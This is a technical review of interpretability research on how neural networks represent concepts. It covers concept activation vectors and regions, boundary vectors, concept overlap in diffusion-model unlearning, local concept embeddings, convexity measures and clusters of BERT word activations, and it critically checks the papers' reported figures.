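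### A benchmark that suits TCAR

The second experiment compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of examples in each class that have the concept, according to human annotations. The table gives the correlation across all class-concept pairs for the last hidden layer.

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECG | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Some TCAV scores looked plainly wrong because they associated American crows with yellow wings and did not associate the digit 2 with curvature. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the networks had learned these concepts as intended, despite these scores.

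TCAR and TCAV measure different things. TCAR estimates the proportion of a class's examples that have the concept, which is also what the benchmark measures. Any accurate concept classifier would therefore do well on the benchmark, even one that worked from the raw pixels without using the network. TCAV measures how often a small step along the concept vector raises the output for the class. Suppose that nearly all zebra photographs show grass, but the zebra output doesn't depend on it. TCAR for grass would be close to 1, and a much lower TCAV score wouldn't be a mistake.

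Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts they expected to matter for the classes, so some of TCAV's misses are probably real failures. But a fairer test of the two boundaries would measure the share of each class on the concept's side of the CAV's hyperplane and compare that with TCAR. A large difference would be surprising on ResNet-50, where the classifiers were almost equally accurate.

TCAR also leaves out what happens after the chosen layer, so it doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the concept. A more flexible classifier is more likely to find information that the network doesn't use.

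TCAR seems to be more stable than TCAV. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) refitted both kinds of classifier many times with different random negative examples. The variance of the fitted classifiers fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, but the variance of TCAV scores often levelled off. They attribute this to TCAV counting the signs of derivatives, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign when an example's derivative is close to zero.

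Curves fitted to results from a network that predicts income from census data give estimates of the variance that would remain with unlimited random examples. The estimate was 0.05–0.10 for TCAV with CAVs from a linear support vector classifier, and at most about 0.005 for TCAR. Difference-in-means vectors reduced TCAV's remaining variance to 0.02 in one layer and 0.0003 in the other, so a better choice of vector removes much of the difference between the methods. CAVs are also faster to compute, since computing time grew linearly with N for CAVs and quadratically for CARs.

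### Medical, robustness and text experiments

In the CAR paper's showcase application, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on records of 171,942 patients to predict who would die of prostate cancer. The inputs were age, a blood test, the tumour's stage and two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tissue looks. Doctors combine the Gleason scores into a grade from 1 to 5. The network never received the grade, but classifiers trained on its last hidden layer recognized each grade with 90–100% accuracy, and higher grades went with higher predicted mortality.

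This study used a linear kernel, so every region was one side of a hyperplane. It shows that concept classifiers can be useful in medicine, but provides no evidence for curved boundaries. If anything, it is slight evidence against them, because a flat boundary was enough even for the middle grades, which have other grades on both sides. The results also may not support the claim that the network rediscovered the grading system. The grade is a simple function of two inputs, so a hidden layer that only preserved the Gleason scores might give similar results.

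TCAR's correlation with the true shares stayed high in two robustness tests. On MNIST, Crabbé and van der Schaar altered the test images slightly to change the network's predictions as much as possible. When they altered every image, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.90. In the second test, they placed the birds in front of random backgrounds, and the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.82.

Their one language experiment was much smaller. They trained a simple network to classify film reviews and looked for the concept "positive adjective", using 90 sentences with such adjectives and 90 lines of poetry without them. The CAR classifier was right on 87% of 60 new sentences. Since all the negative examples were poetry, the classifier may have learned to recognize poetry rather than positive adjectives.

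### Concept boundary vectors

A method can also use the boundary between two concepts to compute a vector instead of a region. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) starts from two sets of activations, such as those of the digits 8 and 0. For every activation, the algorithm finds the nearest one in the other set, then keeps the pairs that mark the border between the sets. It subtracts one member of each pair from the other, scales each difference to length 1, and looks for the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences. If that vector must also have length 1, the solution is the average of the scaled differences, rescaled to length 1. The result resembles a difference in means computed only from the border pairs.

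Walker compared these vectors with CAVs on a small MNIST network, treating each digit as a concept:

- **Effect on the output.** A small step along the boundary vector from one digit to another raised the second digit's output more than a step along the CAV in almost all cases. It also lowered the first digit's output more. These effects grow with the length of the vector, and Walker's formula doesn't rescale the vectors, so differences in length could contribute.
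- **Size of the change needed.** Turning a 0 into a 2 took a smaller change along the boundary vector. This also held for activations far from the border, which suggests that the vector hadn't merely fitted the few pairs behind it.
- **Addition.** The vector from digit A to digit B plus the vector from B to C should resemble the vector from A to C. Boundary vectors passed this test more often than CAVs.

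The comparison leaves out difference in means, which passes the addition test perfectly because (mB − mA) + (mC − mB) = mC − mA, where mA, mB and mC are the centroids. A good score may therefore reflect how closely a vector follows the line between two groups more than how well the method captures the boundary between them. Walker also defines the CAV classifier without a constant term, which forces its hyperplane through the origin and may put CAVs at a disadvantage.

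In a larger image network, a vision transformer, boundary vectors were usually more consistent between neighbouring layers. But later layers had fewer border pairs, so each vector depended on fewer examples. Finding the pairs is also slow because the algorithm compares every activation in one set with every activation in the other.

Boundary vectors don't solve the stripes problem. In the four-point example, each positive point is equally close to both negative points, so the differences (0, 1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) cancel out. Walker assumes that a hyperplane separates the concepts and that one vector can capture most of a concept's meaning. Both assumptions are reasonable for digits that a network has learned to tell apart. Walker's measurements suggest that the assumptions are needed, because both boundary vectors and CAVs had less effect on the output where the border was more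 complex.

### Overlapping regions in image generators

Researchers have since used regions in unlearning, which aims to remove a concept from a trained model. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning in diffusion models, which generate images from text by removing noise step by step. Someone who removes horses from such a model usually wants to keep donkeys. Wang and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the two concepts occupy overlapping regions of activation space.

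Their regions differ from CARs. No classifier draws a boundary between positive and negative examples. A concept's region is the set of activations from all prompts that lead to an image of the concept, plus a margin around each activation. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the region's volume that also belongs to other concepts' regions. (It has no connection with the kernel above.)

From this they derive a lower limit on the damage to other concepts. Suppose that after unlearning, no prompt produces the concept with a probability above ε, and that moving an activation by one unit changes this probability by at most L. A prompt that used to produce the concept every time must then have its activation moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the region also belongs to other concepts, their activations must move too, and the average shift γ satisfies

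γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

With ε = 0.05 and their estimate of L = 0.174, the limit is about 4.9 for κ = 0.89 and 1.5 for κ = 0.27. The argument's last step needs an extra assumption, because a share κ of the dog region isn't necessarily a share κ of the prompts for everything else.

Volumes in high-dimensional spaces are impractical to compute, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They ran 50 prompts per concept through Stable Diffusion v1.4 and recorded activations from a middle layer halfway through denoising. The estimate is the share of the target's activations that lie within a set distance of at least one activation of a related concept. That distance is the median distance between pairs of the target's activations. The estimate came to 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

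They then tested thirteen unlearning methods on these five concepts. None removed the target from more than 90% of images while scoring above 80 on related concepts, where the original model scores 100. STEREO, the most aggressive method, removed the target almost completely but scored only 18 on related concepts. That score fell steadily as the estimated overlap rose, from 32 for castles to 2 for dogs. With five more targets and four methods, scores for related concepts again tended to fall as overlap rose, but the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant for any single method.

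Part of this pattern may follow from the choice of related concepts. The ones for dogs were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A picture of a beagle is a picture of a dog, so its activation belongs to the dog region by definition, and a method that removes dogs should remove beagles. Castles were compared with palaces, cathedrals and other buildings, most of which aren't castles. Among the concepts related to horses, mares alone covered 78% of the horse activations and ponies 72%, but donkeys and zebras, which aren't horses in the everyday sense, covered only 41% and 30%. Distinct animals still overlap, but much less than the headline number suggests.

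Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the direct evidence for clusters is modest. They plotted the activations for ten concepts in two dimensions, and each concept formed its own group, with horses, ponies and donkeys near one another. They write that these plots don't prove overlap in the strict sense their theorem requires, but do support the weaker claim that a concept's activations gather in one area and that related concepts often have neighbouring areas. The evidence is also limited because every prompt named its concept, whereas the definition of a region includes prompts like "a jockey at the racetrack", which can produce a horse without mentioning one.

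The estimated overlap depends heavily on the denoising step and the layer at which it is measured. For castles, the estimate was 0.77 at step 10 of 50, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. Across six layers at step 25, it ranged from 0 to 0.39. In SDXL, a newer model, the estimate for castles was 0.72, higher than the 0.65 for cats. Within Stable Diffusion v1.4, the ranking of the concepts changed much less than the values, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on the ranking.

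## How the examples of one concept are spread: sub-concepts, overlap and convexity

A concept vector gives the direction in which examples of a concept differ from everything else, and a concept activation region marks the boundary between them. Neither shows whether the examples form one compact group or several separate ones, or whether some lie among the examples of another concept. Researchers have tried to measure how the examples are spread by fitting a vector to each image, fitting many vectors to random samples of the data, and checking whether points between two examples still belong to the concept.

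### One vector per image

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) builds on Net2Vec, an earlier method for segmentation (marking which pixels show a concept). Net2Vec fits a single vector to a whole dataset. The vector's dot product with the activations at each position in an image should be positive where the concept appears and negative elsewhere. Mikriukov and colleagues solve the same problem for one image at a time, so each image gets its own vector, called a local concept embedding (LoCE).

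To fit a LoCE, they compute v·h at every position, enlarge the resulting map to 100 × 100 pixels, and squash each value to a number Pᵢ between 0 and 1. A hand-drawn mask supplies the right answer: cᵢ is 1 for pixels that show the concept and 0 for the rest. Starting from v = 0, an optimizer then adjusts v in 50 steps to increase the agreement

A(v) = (1/n) Σ [α Pᵢ cᵢ + (1 − α)(1 − Pᵢ)(1 − cᵢ)]

where n is the number of pixels and α is the share of pixels outside the concept. (The paper prints this expression as a loss to be minimized, but it grows as the two masks agree better, so a minus sign seems to be missing.) The weight α matters for small objects. If a car covers 10% of the image, then α = 0.9, and a vector that labels every pixel as background earns only half of the maximum, even though 90% of its labels are right.

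A LoCE holds the weights of a small linear classifier rather than an activation, so it depends on the object's surroundings as well as on the object. Suppose a cat appears with a sofa in one image and with a dog in another, and the activation is (1, 1) at every position on the cat, (1, 0) on the sofa and (0, 1) on the dog. The vector (−1, 2) separates the cat from the sofa, and (2, −1) separates it from the dog. Their cosine similarity is −0.8, although the cat's activation is the same in both images. Mikriukov and colleagues regard this sensitivity as useful because it lets them search for an object in a particular setting. A search with the LoCE of a cat beside a monitor mostly returned other cats beside monitors. But the sensitivity also means that two clusters of LoCEs need not correspond to two clusters of activations.

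One of the two methods used to cluster the vectors is hierarchical clustering. It starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters, until all the vectors are in one cluster. These merges form a tree. When the tree contains several concepts, an algorithm searches it from the top down. It stops at a branch if more than 80% of the branch's vectors belong to one concept, or if the branch holds fewer than 5% of all vectors. Otherwise, it continues to the two smaller branches below.

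The other way is to compress the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together, and fit a Gaussian mixture to the result. The number of Gaussians is chosen using a standard criterion that penalizes extra ones. The Gaussians are easy to plot, but UMAP distorts distances, so we can infer little about the original space from their shapes.

### Distant cars and mislabelled trucks

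The experiments used four image classifiers and two object detectors, which also locate the objects they recognize. The images covered 19 concepts from MS COCO, a collection of cluttered everyday photographs, and 20 from the simpler PASCAL VOC. A third dataset contained 165 pictures of capybaras, an animal that none of the networks had seen in training.

Mikriukov and colleagues score a mask by dividing the area it shares with the true mask by the total area the two cover. On COCO, LoCEs averaged between 0.55 and 0.77 in the tested layers of five networks. In the sixth, a transformer called SWIN, 97% of the fits failed in the earliest layer, but a later layer reached 0.65. These figures are upper limits, because each LoCE was scored on the image it was fitted to.

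Averaging the LoCEs in each cluster gives vectors that can be used on new images. These cluster averages segmented about as well as Net2Vec's single vector, or slightly better. The average of all of a concept's LoCEs did worse than Net2Vec, and about as well as a version of Net2Vec restricted to 16 of the layer's channels.

We would expect this pattern if concepts had several distinct groups of examples, but it has other possible causes. The comparison used the best-matching cluster average, and a method that can choose from several vectors has an advantage over one with a single vector. Averaging can also hurt when there is only one group. In the cat example, the two vectors average to (0.5, 0.5), which gives the cat a score of 1 and the sofa and the dog 0.5 each. All three scores are positive, so the sofa and the dog would also count as cats.

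The clusters are better evidence for sub-concepts. In both object detectors, the LoCEs for "car" split into near, mid-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had only the first two groups, perhaps because their training photographs mostly show objects up close, or because their later layers use coarse grids that lose small objects. Mikriukov and colleagues chose by hand where to cut the clustering tree, so the exact number of groups means little. They also found clusters of people playing tennis, playing baseball, skiing and surfing. The background could explain much of this grouping, since surfers appear against water and skiers against snow.

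Different concepts also shared clusters. A clustering's purity is the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. In each network's best layer, purity ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 on COCO and from 0.38 to 0.72 on PASCAL VOC, with roughly 17 to 28 clusters. More than 20% of LoCEs' immediate neighbours belonged to a different concept. Some of the mixing within clusters comes from the clustering algorithm, which stops dividing small branches even when they contain several concepts.

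Examples of cars, buses and trucks overlapped in all six networks, as did examples of buses and trains, and of cats and dogs. The researchers found two causes in the mixed vehicle clusters. The label "truck" covered vans, pickups and articulated lorries, some of which resemble cars or buses. Annotators had also labelled some objects as both a car and a truck, which produced two nearly identical vectors with different labels for each object. Some networks also had low separation between boats and elephants, which both appear near water, and between people and horses, which appear together.

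One separation measure divides the smallest distance between any two LoCEs from different concepts by the largest distance within the combined set, so a single object with two labels can bring the score close to zero, however far apart the other vectors are. A second measure counts how many of a concept's vectors lie closer to some vector of another concept than to any other vector of their own concept. By this measure, "car" intruded most on "truck". The researchers suspect this is partly because cars were so numerous.

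Distances between LoCEs can also be used to find unusual examples. For each vector, Mikriukov and colleagues add up the distances to all other vectors of the same concept, then inspect the images with the largest totals. These included a capybara whose mask contained only its outline, a "person" with only a hand visible, and animals in rare settings. The method is a practical way to find faulty labels. Whether networks also make more mistakes on these images remains untested.

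Mikriukov and colleagues use their results to criticize both single vectors and sharply separated regions. A single vector averages a concept's sub-concepts together, so the differences between them are lost. A region with a strict boundary, such as a concept activation region, can have several pieces, but each activation must be either inside or outside it, even where the activations for cars and trucks mix. A probability distribution can have several peaks and can overlap with another concept's distribution.

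The case against single vectors is stronger than the case against boundaries, because two detectors with quite different designs yielded the same groups of cars. The case against boundaries relies on overlap that comes partly from double labels and shared backgrounds. A classifier with a curved boundary can also be trained despite some overlap, but it provides no measure of how mixed the examples near its boundary are.

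### A Gaussian over trained vectors

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, also replace the single vector with a distribution, this time in language models. Their concern is that a concept vector changes with the examples used to train it. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "tennis tournament", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts about the concept and 5,000 about other things. They drew 1,000 texts of each kind at random and trained a CAV on the activations of the last token. After 1,000 rounds of this, they computed the mean μ of the vectors and the variance of each coordinate, which gives the distribution

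w ~ N(μ, diag(σ₁², …, σd²))

The diagonal matrix leaves out correlations between coordinates. The result is called a Gaussian concept subspace (GCS), although it is a cloud around a point and not a subspace in the usual sense. New concept vectors are sampled from this cloud, usually within one standard deviation of the mean.

The width of the cloud of classifiers depends little on how the concept's examples are spread. Suppose texts about birds formed two clusters, one for garden birds and one for penguins. Nearly every random sample would contain both kinds, so the 1,000 classifiers would be similar and the cloud would have a single peak. Wenkmann and Garreau's results for CAVs suggest that larger samples would make the cloud even narrower.

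Mikriukov and colleagues give the same reason for fitting one image at a time. If 10 of 100 examples belong to a sub-concept, the chance that a random sample of ten contains exactly those ten is about 6 in 100 trillion. A GCS therefore measures uncertainty about a concept vector and would miss the sub-concepts that LoCEs are meant to find.

Zhao and colleagues call a sampled vector faithful if it resembles the trained vectors and classifies texts as well as they do. They tested faithfulness on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B. Trained vectors for the same concept had cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another. Sampled vectors had similarities above 0.93 with one another and between 0.88 and 0.93 with the trained vectors.

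These figures follow almost entirely from the way the samples are drawn. If every coordinate must fall within one standard deviation of its mean, its variance drops to about 29% of the original. An average similarity of 0.85 among trained vectors then implies about

- 1 / (1 + 0.29 × 0.176) ≈ 0.95 among sampled vectors
- 1 / √(1.176 × 1.051) ≈ 0.90 between sampled and trained vectors

where 0.176 is the total variance divided by the squared length of the mean, chosen to give 1/1.176 = 0.85. Any set of vectors with the same mean and variance would have passed this part of the test.

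Sampled vectors were usually as accurate as trained ones, and sometimes more accurate, especially when they lay close to the mean. This is plausible because averaging many classifiers tends to cancel their individual errors. But the comparison slightly favours the sampled vectors, because each trained vector was tested on the 8,000 texts left out of its own sample, while the sampled vectors were tested on all 10,000, which had together determined the mean. The vectors also reflected how concepts are related, with sports events closer to each other than to animals or films, but the mean vectors alone would show this.

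To test steering, Zhao and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B for angry film reviews and tried to make them joyful. In every layer except the first and last, they moved the last token's activation a fraction a of the way towards a scaled concept vector. GPT-4o then gave each review two ratings from 0 to 10, one for joyfulness and one for how repetitive or chaotic it was. The table lists the strength a at which each vector produced the most joyful reviews.

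| Steering vector | Strength | Joyfulness (higher is better) | Repetitive or chaotic (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.069 | 1.80 | 5.44 |
| One classifier trained on all texts | 0.069 | 3.02 | 5.92 |
| GCS, within 1σ | 0.064 | 2.98 | 4.86 |
| GCS, within 2σ | 0.059 | 2.63 | 5.85 |
| GCS, within 3σ | 0.064 | 2.57 | 5.63 |
| GCS, within 4σ | 0.074 | 2.72 | 6.80 |
| GCS, within 5σ | 0.059 | 2.46 | 4.77 |

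Zhao and colleagues conclude that the vectors within 1σ balance joyfulness and fluency best. These vectors matched the single classifier on joyfulness and produced more orderly text. But to simplify the experiment, the researchers steered with the average of the samples in each range instead of individual samples.

The Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, so the average of many samples is close to μ whichever range they come from. The five GCS rows should therefore describe nearly the same vector, and the differences between them roughly show how noisy the ratings are. Joyfulness varies by 0.5 across these rows and disorder by 2.0, while the 1σ vector beats the single classifier on disorder by only 1.1. On this evidence, the averaged vector steers about as well as the vector from one classifier trained on all the data. Both clearly beat the difference in means on joyfulness, although even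 the best scores were only about 3 out of 10. The experiment compares three ways to obtain a single vector, so it doesn't show whether a distribution would steer better.

### Conceptual spaces

In his theory of conceptual spaces, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent things as points in a space where less similar things are farther apart. He also proposed that a natural concept occupies a convex region of this space, so if two shades both count as red, every shade on the line between them does too. Natural concepts here are roughly those that many languages have a word for and that children learn without much instruction.

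The theory fits the idea that people categorize things by comparing them with prototypes, or typical examples. If people assign each new object to the nearest prototype, each concept occupies a Voronoi cell, which is always convex. Gärdenfors also argues that convex concepts are easier to learn from a few examples, because a learner can assume that anything between those examples also belongs to the concept, and easier for two speakers to agree on.

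The philosopher Hernández-Conde argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that all the arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions. In a neural network, anyone with access to the activations can test directly whether a concept forms a convex region.

### Two convexity scores

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) defines two scores for the region that a network assigns to a class.

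To measure **Euclidean convexity**, they choose pairs of activations that the network puts in the same class and mark ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair. They feed each point through the remaining layers and record the share of points that the network also puts in that class.

**Graph convexity** allows for curved arrangements. The measure links each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest route through these links between two activations of the same class. The pair's score is the share of intermediate stops that belong to that class, so four out of five gives 0.8. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no connecting route scores 0.

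The two scores can differ. A class whose activations form a crescent can have high graph convexity, because routes through neighbouring points follow the curve, but low Euclidean convexity, because straight lines cut across the gap. The reverse happens when a class forms separate groups within one convex region. Straight lines between the groups stay in the region, but there may be no route through neighbours, or only one that passes through another class. Across classes, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57.

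Both scores use the labels that the network predicts, whether or not they are correct. This makes one result certain in advance. In the last layer, the network picks the class k with the highest score sk(h), a weighted sum of activations. Take two activations x and y in class k and a point z = tx + (1 − t)y between them. Then, for any other class j,

sk(z) = t sk(x) + (1 − t) sk(y) > t sj(x) + (1 − t) sj(y) = sj(z)

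so z is also in class k. Euclidean convexity in the last layer is therefore always 100%, and only the earlier layers and the graph score can tell us anything new.

### Convexity across five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues measured convexity in networks that had first learned from unlabelled data. They measured it before fine-tuning (further training on the labelled task), with a linear classifier on top to supply the class labels, and again afterwards. The table includes the graph score that randomly assigned labels would produce before fine-tuning.

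| Data | Network | Classes | Graph score, random labels | Accuracy before / after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% / 84% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5% | 60% / 69% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9% | 64% / 99.9% |
| Microscope images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 13% | 85% / 94% |
| Movement recorded at the wrist | ResNet | 4 | 25% | 72% / 77% |

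Graph convexity was well above the random level for all five kinds of data, and fine-tuning generally raised both graph and Euclidean convexity. For blood cells, it raised graph convexity in the last layer from 78.4% to 98.9%. For wrist movement, Euclidean convexity before fine-tuning was already about 80% in the first layer examined. In the text model before fine-tuning, Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half of the network while graph convexity hardly changed.

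Random labels are an easy baseline to beat, because a class will score higher than they do whenever neighbouring activations tend to share a label, which is true of almost any useful representation. The scores also depend on the number of classes and examples, so a higher score for blood cells than for photographs doesn't mean that the blood-cell concepts are more convex.

Tětková and colleagues then asked whether the fine-tuned network is better at recognizing classes that were more convex before fine-tuning. The share of a class's examples that the network recognized had a correlation of 0.22 with graph convexity and 0.24 with Euclidean convexity, each give or take 0.06. Correlations of this size account for only about 5% or 6% of the variation between classes, though the paper calls the association strong. The correlations also pool classes from datasets whose convexity scores are not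 directly comparable. Convexity needn't be the cause, because a class that is already well separated from the others is likely to be both more convex and easier to learn.

The link to learning from few examples is even less direct, because fine-tuning used full training sets. The correlations in the preprint support only a modest tendency for models with more convex regions to learn a specialist task better. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a news item from the researchers' university about a later journal version, Jensen (2025) makes the stronger claim that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn the task.

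A follow-up paper, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), found that convexity in vision transformers correlates with how well the networks' representations match data on human behaviour, both before and after fine-tuning.

### Convex regions, centroids and hyperplanes

Convexity matters for the choice between clusters and vectors because the average of any points in a convex region is also in the region, so one centroid can stand for the whole concept. If a region is in several pieces, the average can fall outside it. For example, if near cars gather around (0, 0), distant cars around (10, 0), and trucks around (5, 0), the average of the two groups of cars falls among the trucks. Such a concept needs a centroid for each piece. Joining convex concepts with "or" can produce regions of this kind, but joining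 them with "and" always gives a convex region.

A convex region can still contain several clusters. If the example had no trucks and the network labeled everything between the two groups as a car, the region would be convex and would contain (5, 0), but no actual car would have an activation nearby. High convexity scores are therefore compatible with the sub-concepts that LoCEs revealed. In the wrist-movement data, the last layer was fully convex by the Euclidean score but not by the graph score. Tětková and colleagues suspect this is because each region contained disconnected groups. In such a case, a single centroid would be enough to identify the class, but moving an activation there could make it unlike any that real inputs produce.

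Convexity is compatible with linear methods. The concept side of a hyperplane, where w·h + b > 0, is convex, because every point between two points with positive scores also has a positive score. Convexity helps linear classifiers, since a hyperplane can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. A concept vector fails on the striped animals at opposite corners of a square because the region for "striped" is not convex.

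Both convexity scores use only points between examples, where a half-space and a compact cluster can give identical results. Telling them apart would require moving activations beyond the range of the data and checking whether the network still treats them as instances of the concept.

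## Clusters of word representations in language models

A language model produces a separate activation for each occurrence of a word, so the same word can appear in several places in activation space. For example, the 9.6 in "9.6 per cent" may fall in a different cluster from the 9.6 in "9.6 billion euros". In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used such differences to look for concepts that nobody had chosen in advance. They defined a concept as a group of words in context that share some linguistic relation, and treated each cluster of activations as a candidate concept.

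### From news sentences to labelled clusters

BERT is an early language model from Google that people mostly use to classify or tag text. Dalvi and colleagues took 250,000 sentences from news articles. They discarded function words such as "the", as well as words that occurred only once or more than ten times. This left about 210,000 words in context. They recorded each word's activation in every layer of BERT and clustered each layer separately.

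They used hierarchical clustering, as Mikriukov and colleagues later did for LoCEs, and stopped merging when 1,000 clusters remained. At each step, Ward's criterion picks the clusters A and B with the lowest merging cost

cost = [nA nB / (nA + nB)] × |mA − mB|²

where nA and nB are the numbers of activations in the clusters and mA and mB are their centroids. The cost is the amount by which the merger raises the total squared distance between activations and their centroids. K-means tries to minimize the same total, but it can move activations between clusters, while hierarchical clustering never undoes a merger.

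Three annotators then examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of the clusters (87.1%) meaningful. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also considered whether pairs of neighbouring clusters in the merging tree, such as American and British rock bands, formed a meaningful larger group. They judged that 142 of 187 pairs did, with a kappa of 0.64.

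Annotators counted a cluster as meaningful if its words shared any property, even a prefix. But most of the labels were quite specific. Of the 174 they created, 152 described meanings, such as places in Germany or ice hockey. Some clusters reflected social associations in BERT's training data. One grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with "moms" and "granny", even though the sentences didn't mention anyone's gender.

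Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 last-layer clusters with standard linguistic categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to one category. Parts of speech matched 30% of clusters and capitalization patterns 23%, while every other scheme matched 10% or fewer. When they merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, 50% of clusters matched. A cluster that doesn't match a category can still be sensible. For example, one unmatched cluster grouped nouns for foods and plants but included both singular and plural forms, which belong to different grammatical categories.

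Labelling clusters by hand is slow, so later studies used language models instead. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) found that people accepted ChatGPT's labels for 90.7% of clusters, and rated them as good as or better than the human labels for 75.5%. ChatGPT did worse on clusters based on spelling or syntax. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for 500 clusters of program code, where the models' labels were often more consistent than those of computer science students.

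Dalvi and colleagues first tried to add new words to the BERT clusters by assigning each word to the nearest centroid. This was inaccurate, which they attribute to the clusters' irregular, non-spherical shapes. A logistic regression classifier worked better, with 75% precision on held-out data. Both methods draw flat boundaries and give each cluster a convex cell, but logistic regression can tilt and shift the boundaries to fit the data. The result therefore shows that distance to a centroid is a poor guide to membership, but not that the clusters need curved boundaries.

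### Explaining a single prediction

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, turned these clusters into explanations of individual predictions. Their method, Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), has four steps:

1. Cluster the activations of words from the training data into 400 or 600 clusters, using at most 20 occurrences of each word.
2. For a new input, score each word's contribution to the prediction with Integrated Gradients, and keep the top words that together account for half of the total.
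3. Assign the activation of each remaining word to a cluster, using a logistic classifier trained on the cluster numbers.
4. Ask ChatGPT what the members of the cluster have in common with the input.

BERT and similar models add a special classification token to each input and base their prediction on its final activation. This token usually has the highest attribution score in the last layer, so for tasks such as judging film reviews, LACOAT returns a cluster of similar sentences instead of similar words.

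The third step is less reliable in later layers. In BERT's early layers, the classifier found the right cluster for nearly every held-out activation. In the last layer, it found the right cluster for 84% of them on part-of-speech tagging and 68% on film reviews, although the right cluster was among its top five predictions at least 94% of the time. Some explanations will therefore show a neighbouring cluster instead of the right one.

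Four annotators judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions. By majority vote, the cluster was related to the input in 48 cases and helped them understand the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's descriptions of the clusters helped in only 17 cases and were accurate in only 22. In another comparison, annotators rated LACOAT at least as useful as two other explanation methods for 89% of samples. That figure includes ties, and LACOAT showed clusters from three layers while the other methods showed only one.

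Yu and colleagues tested whether the clusters affect the predictions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They subtracted a cluster's centroid from the classification token's last-layer activation and let the model finish its prediction. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removing centroid | Predictions changed | Predictions changed, random vector |
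|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

A simple example suggests another reading of the first two results. Suppose the first coordinate is 10 for every review and the second is positive for good reviews and negative for bad ones. A mildly positive review at (10, 0.5) belongs to a cluster with centroid (10, 1). Subtracting the centroid leaves (0, −0.5), so the review now looks negative. A review at (10, 1.5) in the same cluster becomes (0, 0.5) and stays positive. If activations lie evenly around their centroid, about half the predictions will flip, which is close to what happened on the two-class tasks.

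The same would happen with any cluster that is compact and contains only one class, whatever else its members share. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the clusters for film reviews consisted almost entirely of one class. A random vector is a weak control because it is nearly perpendicular to the few directions that affect the output. Subtracting the centroid of another cluster of the same class would show whether the specific concept matters. This explanation fits the third task less well. Yu and colleagues suspect that fewer predictions changed there because the relevant information is spread across several concepts.

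### The memory cost of pairwise distances

Hierarchical clustering has to compare every activation with every other one. For a million words, which is a small corpus, the number of distinct pairs is

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

Storing the distances between all pairs of a million BERT activations takes about 4 terabytes at 8 bytes per distance, while the activations themselves fit in about 3 gigabytes. In practice, the total can be higher. Dalvi and colleagues needed about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 activations, and a million would need 25 times as much, or 10 terabytes.

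K-means avoids this problem because it compares activations only with centroids. With 600 clusters, a million words require 600 million distances per round. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, tested whether k-means, which needs less computation, finds worse concepts. They fine-tuned BERT on three sets of linguistic labels, which aligns its later layers with those labels, and made 600 clusters from the last layer. The first number in each cell of the table is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words had the same label. The second is the share of labels that matched at least one cluster.

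| Labels | Hierarchical, 222,000–245,000 words | K-means, same words | K-means, 797,000–923,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8% / 60.0% | 60.2% / 60.0% | 68.3% / 75.5% |
| Detailed grammatical categories | 67.2% / 22.6% | 70.5% / 23.6% | 76.8% / 25.9% |
| Semantic categories | 46.8% / 50.7% | 58.8% / 59.7% | 68.0% / 67.2% |

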